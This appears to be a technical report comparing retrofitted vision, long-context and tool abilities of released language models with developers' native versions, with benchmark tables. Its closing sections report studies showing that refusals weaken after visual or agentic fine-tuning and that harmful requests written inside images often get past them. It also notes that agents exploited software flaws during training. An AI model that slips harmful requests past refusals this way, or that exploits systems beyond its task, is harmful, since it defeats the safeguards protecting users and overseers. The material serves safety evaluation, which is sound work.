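Testing a trained controller in simulation is fairly cheap. Larchenko and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes across all 100 household tasks in about 20 hours, for about $300. To run such a test, the developer of a language model would first need a controller built on that model, and training OpenVLA took two weeks on 64 GPUs. Controlling a robot through tools needs no such training, so a developer could test it before release with the same weights it plans to publish.

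## Measuring retrofitted models against natively trained ones

To measure how much weaker a retrofitted model is, a tester would compare it with an otherwise equivalent natively trained model, with a backbone of the same size and date, the same training data and the same effort in testing. Almost no published comparison meets these conditions.

### Why most comparisons are unfair

A model with a larger or newer backbone can answer more questions about images correctly even if its vision is no better. umans-ai compared its DeepSeek V4 Flash retrofit with two much smaller and older models, and says it included their scores only for context.

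Training data differs even more. Baseten trained its connector on 66,000 images, while Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). A performance gap between two such models could come entirely from the amount of training rather than from when the images were added.

Test settings can affect a score as much as the model does. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual perception, Kimi K2.6 scored 39.8% when it answered directly and 68.5% when it could also run Python code, according to Moonshot's release announcement. Moonshot allowed K2.6 up to 98,304 tokens for a direct answer and averaged three runs. Failed runs can also distort a comparison. When Moonshot tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on images, the model gave no output on about 10% of the questions even after three retries, and Moonshot counted these as wrong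 answers.

Builders of retrofits can't easily train a native version of the same model for comparison, because doing so for GLM-5.2 would cost as much as developing a new model. The controlled evidence therefore comes from experiments in which developers trained several versions of their own models.

### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, separate networks process images and text before the two are combined, as when a connector joins a vision encoder to an already trained language model. In early fusion, a single network processes both from its first layer. Some researchers also use "early fusion" to mean that training includes images from the start.

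Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models to compare the two designs. In the main comparison, every model started from random weights. The models had between 300 million and 3 billion weights and trained on up to 400 billion tokens. Captioned images made up 45% of the data, documents mixing text and images another 45%, and plain text 10%. The researchers then fitted a formula to the loss L on data the models had not seen:

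L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the lowest loss that any amount of training could reach. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. For both designs, the best achievable loss fell with the training compute C at almost the same rate, in proportion to C^(−0.049). Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.049) = 0.89.

Early fusion did slightly better in small models, trained faster and used less memory. Late fusion needed more weights to reach the same loss. After further training on LLaVA's instruction examples, the early-fusion model averaged 47.6% on five sets of image questions, compared with 46.8% for the late-fusion model.

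A separate encoder is therefore not much of a handicap. But this comparison doesn't show the effect of introducing images late in training, because the late-fusion models were trained on images throughout.

Another of the group's experiments is closer to a retrofit. The researchers took DCLM-1B, a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text, and continued its training on text and images. They compared it with a model that started from random weights. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but it needed up to 1 trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text and images.

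Shukor and colleagues suggest that native training may be more efficient than retrofitting once the compute for DCLM-1B's text training is counted. For outsiders using a model that others have released, retrofitting is more efficient because the text training is already done.

The mixture-of-experts models in the study developed some experts that mainly processed images and others that mainly processed text, especially in the first and last layers. A frozen text-only backbone cannot develop image experts, which may limit retrofits of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. However, the study's models were hundreds of times smaller and used only 224-pixel images.

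### Introducing images at different times

Moonshot directly tested when to introduce images by training three versions of a model on the same total amounts of text and image data, adding the images at different points in training. The later the images were added, the larger their share of the remaining data.

| Images introduced | Image share from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
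|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway through | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Introducing images late lowered scores by 1.6 to 4.8 points on the visual tests and by 0.7 to 2.4 points on the text tests. These gaps are real but small, and they are the closest we have to a measurement of the effect of late introduction alone. However, all the weights in the late version were free to change, and half of its remaining data was visual, so it had far more visual training than a connector retrofit gets.

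Kimi K2.5 is less native than Moonshot's description suggests. Its joint training started from a nearly finished checkpoint of Kimi K2, a text model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and continued for another 15 trillion. Moonshot therefore introduced images about halfway through the two models' combined training. Just before the joint training, it ran a very short stage that updated only the connector between the encoder and the language model. Baseten also trained only a connector, so its retrofit stops roughly where Moonshot's main visual training began.

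Z.ai describes a similar approach in *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026). It mixed text and images from pretraining onwards, then applied reinforcement learning to more than 30 types of task at once. The reinforcement learning raised scores by 7.7% on chart understanding and 4.2% on reading text in images, but by only 1.8% on a group of reasoning tests that includes MMMU. Z.ai reports no version that received images late, so its results show that joint training works well but not that it works better than adding images later.

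### Image scores in 2026

The table compares retrofits on frozen backbones with open-weight models whose developers trained them on images. The scores for Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's vision model, come from Moonshot's report.

| Model | How it got image input | MMMU (validation) | MMMU-Pro | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten's GLM-5.2 | Connector, frozen backbone | Not reported | 55% | Not reported |
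| GLM-5.2-VL | Connector, frozen backbone | 52.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| umans-ai's DeepSeek V4 Flash | Cross-attention, frozen backbone | 54.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Developer's training | 80.6% | 69.3% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Developer's joint training | 84.3% | 78.5% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Developer's joint training | Not reported | 79.4% | 39.8% |

The most informative pair is Baseten's model and Kimi K2.6, because Baseten took its vision encoder from K2.6. The two models are still 24 points apart on MMMU-Pro. Baseten's backbone, GLM-5.2, is a strong model, so it is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The more likely cause is that Moonshot trained K2.6's encoder and language model together, so each could adapt to the other. In Baseten's model, the connector alone must translate image features shaped for a different backbone.

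GLM-5.2-VL answered 70.8% of humanities and social science questions correctly, compared with 46.2% in technology and engineering and 43.3% in business, according to *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*. This pattern is consistent with a weakness in seeing rather than reasoning, since engineering and business questions often depend on reading exact values from a diagram or table. Those questions may also be harder, so the evidence is only suggestive.

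None of these three retrofits has a published score on a perception test, and MMMU-Pro is a poor substitute. In Moonshot's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74.0% on MMMU-Pro, only 4.5 points below Kimi K2.5, but 14.2% on BabyVision, 22 points below. A model can therefore do well on university-level questions about images but poorly on basic perception. The retrofits' builders warn of trouble with small text and exact positions, so the gap on perception may well be wider than 24 points.

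### Why simple long-context tests flatter a model

Effective context length is the longest input on which a model still performs acceptably. It depends on the test and can be much shorter than the advertised window. Peng and colleagues wrote that YaRN had extended Llama 2's effective context to 128,000 tokens, citing low perplexity over that length. Their models also succeeded at finding a number hidden in the input, but neither result shows that a model can use everything in its window.

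Perplexity barely changes when a model fails to use distant text. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on such text, and that a model unable to use it has a loss of 7 on those tokens instead of 1. Its average loss rises by 6/1,000 = 0.006. This raises its perplexity by 0.6%, for example from 2.37 to 2.38, which is too small a change to see on a graph.

A planted sentence usually shares words with the question, and the model only has to copy one fact from it. NoLiMa, a test from 2025, removes the shared words. For example, the text may say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden, and the model may have to answer which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

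### Advertised and effective lengths

RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues published in 2024, made effective length a standard measure. Models must find several hidden facts at once, ignore misleading ones, follow chains of references, and identify the most common words in a text. A length counts as effective if the model scores above 85.6%, the score of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 at its original length of 4K tokens.

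| Model | Who extended the window | Advertised | Effective on RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Together AI's version | Outsiders | 32K | 4K |
| Llama 3 70B, Gradient's version | Outsiders | 1M | 16K |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 128K | 32K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 128K | 64K |
| GPT-4 (late 2023 version) | OpenAI | 128K | 64K |

The two Llama models with 70 billion weights are fairly closely matched. Gradient advertised a context window eight times as long as Meta's, but its model's effective length was only a quarter of that of Meta's model. The longer window didn't increase the effective length of Together AI's version, but it improved results in Bertsch and colleagues' tests with many labelled examples. Those examples were all relevant to the question, so the model could benefit from them without finding any particular one.

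HELMET, also from 2024, tested models on realistic tasks such as summarising long documents and answering questions with citations. Scores on planted-sentence tests were poor predictors of performance on these tasks.

Developers' own long context windows are often extensions too. Moonshot did the main joint training of Kimi K2.5 on sequences of only 4,096 tokens. It then used YaRN to extend the window to 262,144, training on 500 billion tokens and then another 200 billion as the sequences got longer. That total is about 280 times what Peng and colleagues used for Llama 2. In Moonshot's tests on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, with inputs of up to about 128,000 tokens, Kimi K2.5 scored 61.0%, compared with 54.5% for GPT-5.2, 64.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. YaRN can evidently produce a competitive long-context model if enough training follows.

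Models whose long context windows were built by their original developers also perform poorly at a million tokens. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests models on questions that require analysis of a whole collection of documents. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 82.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.2 and the open-weight Qwen3-235B-Thinking 78.1. At a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 50.7, and MiniMax-M1, an open-weight model that accepts inputs of this length, scored 11.6.

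*LEAPS* shows how much the result depends on the task. In one of its tests, the model has to track balls under cups as the cups swap places. It only needs to know the current positions, however long the list of swaps. Yet as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, some models lost up to 80% of their performance on the benchmark's tasks, while their recall declined far less. At 512,000 tokens, leading closed models were often no better than simple baselines at tracking cups, piles of coins or market orders.

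*LEAPS* instructed models not to solve these tracking tasks with code. An agent with a Python tool could simulate the swaps exactly, so an assessor who expects users to have such a tool should test with one. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help. Reasoning models often did worse than the base models they came from, because they used up their token budget or made assumptions that oversimplified the task.

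### Extension methods on one backbone

*A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) held constant the base model and the training data, which usually differ between studies. It used each method to extend Llama 2 7B from 4K to 32K tokens, and trained the methods that need training on the same billion tokens from a long-text collection.

Methods that rescale RoPE and then fine-tune with full attention worked best. Rescaling without training tended to make the model worse and was very sensitive to settings. Methods that save computation by limiting which tokens can attend to each other, including LongLoRA's training method, also lost accuracy on most tests. Even the best methods had difficulty beyond 32K tokens, the length they were meant to reach.

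Dynamic NTK ranked first among the fine-tuned methods in Lu and colleagues' comparison, whereas the related NTK-aware method had the worst perplexity after training in Peng and colleagues' comparison. Tuning may account for the difference, because Lu and colleagues searched for a better scale factor for NTK scaling at different input lengths but kept the original factors for YaRN and position interpolation. Their study controls for backbone and data, but not fully for tuning effort.

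They also found that perplexity closely tracked scores on practical tasks among the fine-tuned models with full attention. Perplexity can still be a poor measure of effective length. If two models share a backbone and training data, the one with lower perplexity is probably better, but perplexity doesn't measure whether either can combine facts from across a long text. The relationship was less reliable for methods that limit attention, and Gelberg and colleagues saw it fail for YaRN without training.

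### What happens to earlier abilities

Training the backbone on images can damage its text ability, at least for a while. In Moonshot's timing experiment, text scores fell when images first entered the data and then gradually recovered. The version that had images from the start showed no such drop. Moonshot thinks that suddenly adding image vectors disrupts how the model represents language. A builder who stops training early, for lack of money or data, could be left with a model whose text ability hasn't recovered.

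With enough training, developers can avoid the loss. Reinforcement learning on visual tasks even raised Kimi K2.5's text scores:

| Text test | Before visual reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 56.7% | 58.9% |

Moonshot suggests that practice at extracting information from images carries over to similar work with text. These gains come from one stage of training and don't show whether text ability was lost or gained earlier. Z.ai reports that GLM-5V-Turbo kept the coding ability of its text-only counterpart, GLM-5-Turbo, and beat it on three coding tests. DeepSeek also reports comparable text-only agent results for its image model, DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp.

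Skills left out of further training are more at risk of decline. *GLM-5V-Turbo* notes that skills not covered by reinforcement learning sometimes declined, especially those unlike any of the trained tasks. Developers usually publish scores for the skills they worked on, so a list of preserved benchmarks can miss these losses. Evaluations of a fine-tuned model should therefore also cover skills that the developer had no reason to train.

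A frozen backbone avoids the problem for text-only prompts, which pass through unchanged weights and never use the connector. GLM-5.2-VL's makers could therefore list its text and code results as identical to GLM-5.2's. This guarantee does not cover prompts that include an image, as Baseten found when its model at first stopped reasoning about pictures.

Freezing the weights doesn't preserve a model's performance on short prompts when a builder extends the context window, because a fixed RoPE scale factor affects those prompts too. Fine-tuning doesn't fully recover the loss. Lu and colleagues found that the original scale factors made their fine-tuned models noticeably worse on short texts, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost 3.9 points on MMLU when its context was extended to 128K tokens with YaRN. An operator can avoid the loss by keeping the original model for short prompts.

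### How large the gaps are

For images, the 24-point gap on MMMU-Pro comes mostly from how little visual training the retrofits had. In Moonshot's experiment, adding images late lowered scores by less than 5 points when the model got as much visual data as one given images early. Wang and colleagues' fully trained retrofit of gpt-oss-20b came within 8 points on MMMU of Qwen3-VL-235B, a model more than ten times its size. The frozen retrofits' scores are best treated as a lower limit on what a released text model can do with images, since a company with a large budget could get much closer to a native model.

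A model fine-tuned for long context after release nearly matches a native model at finding a clearly marked fact within about 128,000 tokens, but falls well behind on tests that require several facts or several steps. In the RULER results, the two retrofits by outside developers had effective context lengths of an eighth and about a sixtieth of their advertised lengths, compared with a quarter to a half for Meta's and OpenAI's models. Native training has so far offered little advantage in tracking state over hundreds of thousands of tokens, because the leading models also do badly at it.

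## Checking a retrofit against the developer's own later version

A developer sometimes adds an ability to its own model after outsiders have retrofitted the same ability. The developer has the original training data and far more compute than the outsiders. If its version scores much higher than a retrofit of the same backbone, the retrofit didn't bring out everything the model could do, and an assessor who had tested only the retrofit would have underestimated the model.

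The comparison with the developer's later version is never exact, because developers usually change several things in one release. The developer's score also isn't an upper limit, since more training could raise it.

### Llama 3 and Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024. Within weeks, winglian and Gradient had extended its context window from 8,192 tokens to as many as a million. Meta's Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July with a window of 131,072 tokens.

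Meta lengthened the context window of its largest model, which has 405 billion weights, in six stages. They used about 800 billion tokens, more than 500 times as many as Gradient used on the 8-billion-weight model. Meta's model cards list 1.3 million GPU-hours for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and 1.46 million for the Llama 3.1 model of the same size. If the second figure includes the first, the additional training took about 160,000 GPU-hours, or 100 times Gradient's total.

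RULER's scores at each length allow a closer comparison of the two 70-billion-weight versions:

| Input length | Gradient's Llama 3 70B | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 95.1 | 96.5 |
| 16K | 90.8 | 95.4 |
| 32K | 85.4 | 94.8 |
| 64K | 80.9 | 88.4 |
| 128K | 72.1 | 66.6 |

The effective lengths of 16K and 64K make the gap look larger than it is, because Gradient's model missed the passing score at 32K by only 0.2 points. Meta's version was up to 9.4 points better in the middle of the range and 5.5 points worse at 128K. Testing Gradient's version in May 2024 would have given a fair idea of how well Meta's would perform when it came out two months later.

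Meta also trained Llama 3.1 to call tools. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, this raised the 8-billion-weight chat model's score from 60.3% to 76.1%. The 70-billion-weight chat model already did well with prompting alone, and its score rose only from 83.0% to 84.8%.

The smaller model may not have started from quite the same weights in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Its training data ended in March 2023 for Llama 3 and in December 2023 for Llama 3.1, so Meta changed more than the context window and the tool training.

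### Llama 3.2, a retrofit by the developer

Meta added image input with Llama 3.2 Vision on 25 September 2024, using much the same method as outside builders. It inserted cross-attention layers into the 8- and 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 models, which brought them to 11 and 90 billion weights. It trained the new layers and the image encoder but kept the language model frozen, so that developers could replace Llama 3.1 with the new model and get the same text answers.

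The difference was the scale of training. Meta used 6 billion pairs of images and text, and training the smaller model alone took about 245,000 GPU-hours, over a thousand times as many as LLaVA-1.5. The smaller model scored 50.7% on the MMMU validation set, and the larger one 60.3%.

In May 2024, about three weeks after Llama 3 8B came out, the LLaVA group released a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on it. This retrofit scored 41.7%, 9 points below Meta's own version. Some of that gap may come from Meta's newer backbone, and some from Meta having its model reason step by step before answering.

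### Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5

Moonshot released Kimi K2 as a text model in July 2025 and Kimi K2.5, with image input, in January 2026.

Moonshot has not published the cost of the 15 trillion tokens of training in between, but a standard rule gives a rough figure. Training takes about 6 operations per active weight per token, and K2 has 32 billion active weights:

6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

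An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 2 million hours for this. At $2 to $3 an hour, the total would be $4 million to $6 million, which a large company could afford but a hobbyist could not.

K2.5's 84.3% on MMMU shows how well a text model can do on image questions after that much further training. But K2.5 also improved on text tasks. It scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 65.8% for K2 at release, so some of its success on image questions may come from better reasoning. Moonshot could also start from an unfinished checkpoint, whereas outsiders have only the finished model.

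### DeepSeek V4 Flash

Outside builders had attached image connectors to DeepSeek V4 Flash by early August 2026. DeepSeek opened its own image version, V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, to paying developers on 21 August. DoNews (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp 模型开源* that DeepSeek published the weights ten days later under the MIT licence.

The model card for DeepSeek's later version compares it with V4 Flash 0731, the text-only version that umans-ai retrofitted. The first seven tests use only text.

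| Test | V4 Flash 0731 | Vision-Exp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 82.7 | 83.9 | +1.2 |
| NL2Repo | 54.2 | 57.7 | +3.5 |
| CyberGym | 76.7 | 75.3 | −1.4 |
| DeepSWE | 54.4 | 59.3 | +4.9 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 70.3 | 75.9 | +5.6 |
| DSBench-Hard | 59.6 | 63.6 | +4.0 |
| AutomationBench | 25.1 | 25.7 | +0.6 |
| ApexBench (with images) | 26.2 | 36.5 | +10.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam (with images) | 25.2 | 27.3 | +2.1 |
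| Chartography (with images) | Not reported | 64.3 | – |
| ZeroBench (with images) | Not reported | 35.0 | – |

The text scores rose by 2.6 points on average, so adding images did no visible damage to the model's work as a text agent. The rise also makes the image results harder to interpret. The gain on Agents' Last Exam is smaller than the average gain on text, so it may not have come from better vision.

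The text-only model ignored the images in the last group of tests, so 华尔街见闻 cautions in *DeepSeek发布实验性视觉理解模型，多模态Agent能力逼近Opus-4.8* that the two models were not tested on equal terms. The text-only model still reached 92% of Vision-Exp's score on Agents' Last Exam. A user could give it a separate vision model as a tool, as Morishige did. DeepSeek reports no test of that setup, so the 10-point gain on ApexBench probably overstates how much Vision-Exp adds for a user willing to build it.

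The result is strong compared with that of a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 39.4 on ApexBench and 25.7 on Agents' Last Exam. An assessment of V4 Flash's potential based on the connectors available in early August would have been out of date before the end of the month.

### What the community versions were never tested on

None of the published results for the community versions uses a test from DeepSeek's table, so the gap in points between these retrofits and Vision-Exp is unknown. umans-ai reports only MMMU, which DeepSeek left out. For a480's model, the documentation of one server setup lists two successful image requests, with a warning not to treat them as proof that the model is ready for production.

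Comparing the community models with Vision-Exp on the same test would take little compute. vLLM ran Vision-Exp on OCRBench, a set of 1,000 questions about text in images, in just over five minutes on four GPUs. The model got 835 right, doing best at extracting key information from documents (92.5%) and worst at handwritten mathematics (49.0%). Running OCRBench on the community models would show how well they read small text, which their builders report having problems with.

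The released code gives some idea of where the official version should have an advantage. Its connector isn't one of them, according to the layer sizes in 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 多模态开源，我们把它的视觉链路拆了一遍*. It joins each block of 3 × 3 patches into a vector of 9,216 numbers and passes it through two layers:

9,216 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 54.5 million weights

That is only a third more than a480's 40.1 million, but DeepSeek's connector covers more of the picture with each token. It uses at most 384 tokens per image, which cover 384 × 9 = 3,456 patches, or about 677,000 pixels. a480's training images used up to 512 tokens for about 400,000 pixels.

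DeepSeek also changed the backbone's attention. In V4 Flash, each token attends in detail to only the 128 nearest tokens, and to a compressed version of earlier text. A full-size image takes up three times that many tokens, so tokens at the top and bottom of a screenshot could not attend to each other directly. 郑 found that the new code lets each image token attend in detail to the whole image.

The model card mentions only "continued training". It doesn't give the amount of data, the compute or the checkpoint DeepSeek started from. The scores therefore show what the V4 Flash design can do with images, but not how much data and compute an outsider would need to match them.

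### Routing image tokens in V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 9 September 2026. It is a new model, trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, with 552 billion backbone weights compared with V4 Flash's 284 billion. It therefore can't be used to check retrofits of V4 Flash. But DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), explains a change in how image tokens reach their experts, which is relevant to the retrofits.

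For each token, the router gives every expert i a score s_i and adds a correction b_i. It picks the six experts with the highest totals:

s_i + b_i

During training, software lowers the correction b_i for overloaded experts and raises it for idle ones, to spread the work more evenly. The corrections affect only which experts the router picks, because the model still weights the experts' outputs by the original scores.

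V4.1 Flash has separate corrections for text tokens and image tokens because a combined count can hide an uneven split of image tokens among experts. Suppose ten experts share 7,000 text tokens and 1,000 image tokens, with one expert per token. Each expert could handle 800 tokens in total even if one handled 800 of the image tokens and the other nine shared the remaining 200. Counting image tokens separately exposes this imbalance, and correcting them separately fixes it without disturbing how text tokens are distributed.

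郑 found the same technique in the code of Vision-Exp, so DeepSeek was using it before V4.1. In the layers that pick experts by token ID, Vision-Exp chooses experts for image tokens using their vectors, whereas a480 assigned them substitute IDs.

Outsiders could easily copy the corrections. V4 Flash has 43 layers with 256 experts each, so a full set for images is at most 11,008 numbers. Text tokens would never use them, so text answers would stay the same.

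Two later results show how easily these comparisons go wrong. The V4.1 report gives V4 Flash 37.7 on AutomationBench, while the August model card gives it 25.1. Five other scores match exactly, so this is almost certainly the same model, tested with different software around it. The September version of V4.1 Flash was also well short of what its architecture allowed. On 17 October, DeepSeek published new weights with the same architecture, and according to vLLM, they raised the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a hard test of command-line work, from 31.2 to 42.3.

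### Did outsiders prompt the official versions?

The record contains little evidence that hobbyists push developers into adding features, although in all three families the official version came after outside work on the same ability or a similar one.

Meta announced on the day it released Llama 3 that longer context and image input were coming. Moonshot had published a small vision model, Kimi-VL, three months before Kimi K2. DeepSeek was already testing an image mode with some users of its chat app in spring 2026. According to SuanNi's *DeepSeek’s New Multimodal Paradigm Compresses Images 7,056×*, the model behind it was built on V4 Flash. The conclusion of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), published in June, also mentions that work on image input was under way.

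The training also suggests that DeepSeek didn't add vision in response to the connectors. V4.1 Flash's data included images from the start of pretraining, and before that DeepSeek had trained the vision encoder on about 47 billion pairs of images and text. It could hardly have done all this between seeing connectors in early August and 9 September. Outside interest may still have affected when DeepSeek published the weights, but there is no evidence of it.

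Adoption of a particular method is better evidence of influence, and the scaling of RoPE provides several cases:

- Code Llama came out in August 2023, two months after bloc97 proposed raising the base of RoPE, and Meta raised it from 10,000 to 1 million. This is the weakest case. The idea is simple, and Meta had already found position interpolation on its own.
- Alibaba's first Qwen models used dynamic NTK-aware scaling in 2023, and later ones use YaRN.
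- OpenAI used YaRN to give gpt-oss its window of 131,072 tokens. The published settings include the thresholds of 1 and 32 turns that Peng and colleagues chose for Llama.
- DeepSeek used YaRN with a scale factor of 16 to take V4.1 Flash from 65,536 tokens to 1,048,576, according to vLLM.

Llama 3.1 probably belongs on the list too. Its settings contain the same formula as bloc97's NTK-by-parts, with a scale factor of 8 and an upper threshold of 4 turns instead of 32. With Llama 3's base of 500,000, this leaves 29 of the 64 pairs at their original speed, slows another 29 by the full factor and slows the 6 in between by intermediate amounts. Meta doesn't use bloc97's name, but two groups are unlikely to have chosen the same formula by chance.

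Developers adopted a method from outsiders for reducing the compute needed for long context, then trained with it on far more tokens. DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash on 34 trillion tokens before extending its training texts to a million tokens each. That left 11 trillion tokens of training with the longer window, compared with the 2.5 billion Peng and colleagues had used.

For image input, much of the borrowing has been by outsiders from model developers. Baseten, a480 and umans-ai all took their vision encoders from Moonshot, and outsiders can now use DeepSeek's too.

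### Safety assessments of the re-releases

Some of Meta's new safety tests for Llama 3.1 covered the new abilities. Meta tested whether a long series of harmful examples in the prompt could weaken the model's refusals, and trained the model to resist prompts with up to 256 of them. It also had volunteers plan fictitious chemical and biological attacks, with and without a version of the model that could search the web and run code, and found no significant benefit from having it.

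For Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta tested only what it thought images might change. It checked whether the model would identify people in photographs, and whether image input gave the model more scientific ability that could help with weapons, which Meta judged unlikely. It ran no new study of cyberattacks because it believed vision has little to do with them. That assumption was reasonable for a model that answered questions about pictures, but would be a poor one for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen.

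The Chinese re-releases came with less safety evidence. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 includes automated attempts to get harmful answers out of the model, but the K2.5 report doesn't appear to have an equivalent. DeepSeek's model card and announcement for Vision-Exp give no safety results. The only score obviously relevant to misuse is CyberGym, which tests work with software vulnerabilities, and DeepSeek lists it as a measure of ability. Neither document shows whether the model refuses a harmful request when part of it is in a picture.

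The V4.1 report includes more cybersecurity results but no tests of refusals. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, V4.1 Flash scored 15.3%, up from 1.8% for V4 Flash. In response, DeepSeek encourages people to use these abilities responsibly. It also reports that agents exploited recently disclosed software flaws during training, and describes how it tightened the isolation of its training machines. That isolation doesn't carry over to other people's machines when they download the weights. The scores are for the September weights, and vLLM now recommends the stronger October weights.

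## Checking whether safety training survives the changes

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Most people who add vision or tools to a released model don't intend to undo that training, but their changes can weaken it. Researchers have measured the effect by giving a model the same harmful requests before and after a change.

### Refusals before and after visual training

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared three vision models with their language backbones. The prompts contained only text, so any difference had to come from changes to the backbone's weights. One test, XSTest, has 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process. A reply counted as an answer if it contained no standard refusal phrase.

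| Backbone and vision model | Unsafe questions answered, before | After | Harmless questions answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 9.5% | 26.5% | 74.0% | 91.2% |
| Vicuna 13B, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 5.5% | 10.0% | 75.2% | 85.2% |
| Llama 2 7B chat, MiniGPT-v2 | 3.0% | 16.5% | 68.4% | 88.8% |

The vision models answered more questions of both kinds, so part of the change was a general shift towards complying. This shift also removed some unwanted refusals.

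Harmful training examples explain some of the loss in safety. A classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA-1.5's data as unsafe, and retraining without them lowered the smaller model's rate from 26.5% to 22.5%. The larger model's rate fell to 6.5%, or 13 unsafe questions compared with its backbone's 11, so removing the examples reversed almost all of the loss on this test. The cleaned model still resisted a simple jailbreak less well than its backbone did.

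In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered harmful text and images out of the LLaVA data, then trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on it to add image input. The share of harmful text prompts that the model answered harmfully still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Most of these prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests worded to get around refusals. On the other text test, SorryBench, the share rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. For harmful prompts that included an image, the share was 96.2%.

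The model's general language scores hardly changed. An assessor therefore can't conclude from stable text benchmarks that a retrofit has kept its refusals.

### Overwritten training and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have proposed two causes. The new training may overwrite the weights that produce refusals, or image vectors may fall outside the range of inputs on which the developer trained the model to refuse.

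Two experiments suggest that preserving or restoring a model's refusals on text helps much less when the prompt includes an image. Lee and colleagues froze layers 6 to 14 of Llama 2, which earlier work had linked to refusals, and trained the rest. The model kept more of its refusals on text, but improved only modestly on prompts with images. Zong and colleagues tried to repair LLaVA-1.5 with text-only safety examples. The model then refused every plain request in a test of harmful text instructions, but it still answered 87.0% of harmful requests written inside a picture, down from 90.4%.

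Measurements inside the models support the second cause. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell safe from unsafe text instructions using a model's internal activations. When an image accompanied the instructions, the classifiers labelled about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examined ten vision-language models and found that refusals depend on a small set of neurons tied to text, even when the prompt includes an image. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that models whose image and text embeddings are further apart are more likely to answer harmful prompts. That gap appears during pretraining and persists through fine-tuning.

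If the backbone is frozen, only the second cause can apply. The model still refuses the text-only prompts it refused at release, but it may not refuse harmful prompts that include images. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that even a language model's full safety training does not carry over effectively to images.

Training the connector could also suppress refusals about pictures, just as Baseten's connector at first suppressed GLM-5.2's reasoning about them. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which describes a connector for a frozen GLM-5.2, reports results on MMMU-Pro and BLINK. Both tests measure visual ability, so a good score is not evidence that the model refuses harmful requests about pictures.

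### Training on agent tasks

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained three open-weight models on harmless examples of web browsing and, separately, of writing and running code. Before and after this training, they tested the web agents on 63 harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse on imitation websites, and the code agents on 2,085 risky programming tasks, such as deleting system files.

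| | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless web tasks completed | 2.4% → 22.4% | 5.5% → 17.0% | 3.0% → 7.3% |
| Harmful web tasks completed | 23.8% → 61.9% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 14.3% → 57.1% |
| Harmful web tasks refused | 31.7% → 7.9% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Harmless code-agent tasks completed | 71.8% → 71.8% | 22.6% → 72.6% | 70.2% → 85.5% |
| Harmful code tasks completed | 43.4% → 66.1% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 58.3% → 86.0% |
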